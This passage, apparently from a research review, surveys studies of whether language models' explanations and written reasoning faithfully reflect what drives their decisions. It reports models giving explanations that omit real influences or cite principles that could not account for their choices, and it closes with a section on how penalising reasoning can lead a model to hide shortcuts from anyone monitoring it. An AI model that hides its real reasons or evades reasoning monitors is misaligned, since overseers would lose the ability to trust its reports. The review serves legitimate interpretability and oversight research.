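Chen and colleagues also tested whether the structure of the predicates matters. Zha and colleagues did not run this kind of control for SERLfD's weights. In an online shopping task, Chen and colleagues replaced the dependencies with a chain in the order of the agent's steps, and success fell from 63.2 to 49.0 per cent. In mathematics, they kept the same annotations but merged them into one score per answer. This lowered the average from 58.2 to 56.9 per cent for one model and hardly changed it for a larger one.

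These comparisons are good evidence that the predicate rewards helped the agents learn, but they don't reveal the agents' reasons, because the second model names the predicates and the agents never have to.

### Changing one factor

Researchers can test whether an agent states its reasons faithfully by changing one factor in the prompt, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers change the prompt to say that Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

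| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | Faithful | Leaves out a real influence |
| The answer stays the same | Cites a factor that changed nothing | Faithful |

The test can miss an influence when either of two factors is enough to produce the same decision. A self-driving car that turns right if it sees either "right" or "10 miles" would still turn right if the sign showed only one of them. By this test, an explanation that mentioned the distance would be wrong, even though the car uses the distance.

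In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) added hints to difficult science questions and looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so in 54.3 per cent. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the influence.

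Those percentages cover only the top row of the table, so a model that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100. The correlation between whether a factor changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it covers both rows. It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the factors that changed the answer, and 0 if they mention factors regardless of whether they changed it. For example, if half of the inserted words change the answer, and a model's explanations mention 75 per cent of those and 25 per cent of the others, the correlation is 0.5.

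### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with misleading hints become less informative as models learn to ignore such hints. They instead test explanations on ordinary variations between cases. A model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts, once without the explanation and once with it, what the first would answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features.

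The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and the gain is 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy. The improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the errors. The share of errors removed was largest for diabetes, at 42.8 per cent, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent.

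An explanation could improve predictions without containing any special knowledge of the model that wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
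| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But the advantage is small, since explanations from a model that had seen only the question and the answer gave about nine tenths of the benefit. The explanations were therefore useful mostly because they gave a sensible account of the case, as Das and colleagues' system does for *Connect 4* moves without examining the player's network.

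Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the principle it stated could not have settled both decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

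Some of the wrong predictions may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have removed only 77.8 per cent of the errors. The explanations removed 35.6 per cent, so chance accounts for some of the remaining errors, but not most of them.

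When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in sensitive characteristics such as sex, race or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts. They had no obvious reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

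### Training a model to name what influenced it

The counterfactual test can also serve as a reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes the following procedure:

1. The researchers record the model's answer to a question with and without an inserted word or hint.
2. The model receives the altered question together with its own answer and writes 16 different explanations.
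3. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions a factor that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

The model writes its explanation after giving its answer, so editing the explanation could not change the answer. The method is meant to produce accurate reports and does not address causal faithfulness as Causal Self-Talk defines it.

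Training with random inserted words raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B on new questions of the same kind. The reported correlations are higher (0.664 and 0.607) in the other experiments, which used hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but the paper gives the same figures for a different training method. One pair may be a copying error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

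That other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this when the words were random, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when the same models had to explain their decisions freely, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. A model can evidently learn to detect an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its explanations.

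The rewarded models kept much of their improvement on two datasets they had not seen in training, but they did much worse with a different kind of factor. After training on random words, Llama's correlation for hints was only 0.178. Training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. This is a serious limitation, because people most need explanations to name the influences they haven't thought to test.

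The researchers also labeled the influential words before training and did not update the labels. Training may change how the model makes decisions, so it may sometimes have rewarded the model for mentioning words that no longer mattered. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name the wrong factor but give the reader less context.

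In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) train a model to imitate example explanations. To make each example, they hide each word of a sentence in turn and find the one whose absence most reduces the model's confidence in its answer. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the word might be "hate". They then train the model to name this word when asked for the most important one.

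An explanation passes the test if hiding the word it names changes the model's answer. In one sentiment task, training raised the pass rate of the smaller of two models from 12 to 30 per cent. The example explanations themselves passed only 34 per cent of the time, because often no single word can change the answer, so the trained model was close to the best that this kind of training could achieve. In a task about news topics, the same model's pass rate fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

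Doi and colleagues also found some transfer between forms of explanation. Models that had learned to name an influential word became better at rewriting a sentence so that their own answer would change. This makes it less likely that they had only memorised a format, although every form of explanation in the study depended on the same influential words.

### Reasoning before the decision

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested whether it does by reversing the first step of an agent's reasoning and letting the agent continue. The final answer stayed much the same in 92 per cent of general-knowledge cases and 96 per cent of science cases, but in only 20 per cent of mathematical cases.

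An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because the agent could notice the false step and correct it later. The percentages are also rough. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions, but the discussion of the results refers to only 30 pieces of reasoning.

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must contain enough information to determine the answer, the prompt must add nothing relevant that the reasoning omits, and changing the reasoning must be able to change the answer. Reasoning that fails the second condition may look complete even though a hint in the prompt determines the answer.

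Even a reasonable measure of faithfulness can mislead. In one of their measures, Jia and colleagues compare a model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, assuming that a more faithful model depends more on its reasoning. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B looked more faithful than Qwen3-8B, although its reasoning acknowledged far fewer of the hints that had changed its answers. Jia and colleagues rely mainly on a different measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning.

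Some training methods push information through the written reasoning. One of them prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the system calculates the model's update. The idea is the same as hiding the coloured regions from the block-pushing robot. These methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings wrong hints changed fewer answers.

### Driving

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions and produces movements, and some of these models write out their reasoning first. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied such models for driving in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chooses its path. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and the model writes that the next lane is clear and then changes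 lanes. If the reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed.

In a comparison of two versions of an existing driving model on 200 scenes, reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Foutter and colleagues' own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "keep lane", then outputs a path. Their strict definition, mechanistic faithfulness, requires the camera image to affect the path only through this text, so if someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right. Taken literally, this requirement is too strong, because the words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends. A concept bottleneck without coordinates has the same problem.

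Because the strict definition is hard to train for, Foutter and colleagues use a weaker one, behavioural faithfulness, which only requires that the parts fit together. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five pairs of parts, including whether the description matches the image and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre. The driving model earns reward for consistent pairs and for staying close to an expert's path. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from German roads, though the model was trained on American ones.

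| Training of the driving model | Average distance from the expert's path | Attempts with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward based on a judge's comparison with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasoning but slightly lowered accuracy. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini rates highly. A check on 100 examples eases this concern, since Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human judges in about nine cases out of ten.

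Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but does not guarantee it. A model could choose a path directly from the image and then generate an explanation consistent with that path. A better test would be to change the written manoeuvre and see whether the path changes, but they do not report such a test for the finished model.

Foutter and colleagues edited images of 66 scenes to add hazards such as a falling cyclist. One of the comparison models wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with about 4.5 per cent for the others. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times the rate of the strongest alternative, but the difference is between five successes and three, which is too few to show that faithful reasoning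 makes a car safer.

### Deciding whether to speak

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can decide either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The score in the table averages the quality of its decisions to speak and to stay silent, and a perfect score is 1.

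| Version of the model | Reasoning | Score | Missed opportunities to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.096 | 2.6% |
| Original | Yes | 0.536 | 57.9% |
| After training on correct decisions | No | 0.620 | 7.9% |
| After training on correct decisions | Yes | 0.367 | 23.7% |

Without reasoning first, the original model spoke at nearly every moment. Reasoning made it far more selective, but it then missed most of the moments when it should have spoken. The best version decided directly and gave no reasons. Asking it to reason made its decisions much worse, so that reasoning could not explain the decisions it made directly. Only a few dozen of the 400 test moments called for speaking, but larger models also behaved very differently with and without reasoning.

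Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict the decision from the network's activity, in order to find out when the reasoning version decides. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the 0.63 achieved from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. For the trained model that decides directly, a probe scored almost 1 from the start. This suggests that the reasoning version reaches its decision while it writes, though a probe at the end may only be detecting the decision in the text the model has just produced.

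They then altered the reasoning itself. Cutting it off halfway changed many decisions, and replacing the missing half with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. These changes alone don't show that the content matters, because any disturbance of the format pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. But the model's decisions were closer to its original ones with the real first half in place than with filler alone, so the content had a real but modest effect.

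A reward for faithfulness did not increase this effect. For each correct decision, the model earned

r = 1 + 0.3 × dep

where dep was 1 if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision and 0 otherwise. The resulting score of 0.549 was no better than one would expect from chance differences between training runs, and the model did not become more dependent on the content of its reasoning. The formula is probably at fault, because the model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some text, whatever the text contained.

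The training did make the stated reasons more accurate in one sense, as the model more often named the right kind of opportunity, such as a factual error that needed correcting. Agreement rose from 38 to 47 per cent. Mendi and Bent warn against reading this as greater faithfulness. As with SERLfD's weights, a report can describe the task more accurately without telling us more about the agent.

### Penalising the written reasoning

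Training could also make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. In the second case, anyone who monitored only the reasoning would think the shortcuts had stopped.

The reward for mentioning influential words is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the explanation with a measured change in behaviour. If a word changed the answer, an explanation that omits it earns no reward. But the researchers can measure that influence only because they inserted the word themselves. They would have no such measurement for a shortcut that nobody knows about.
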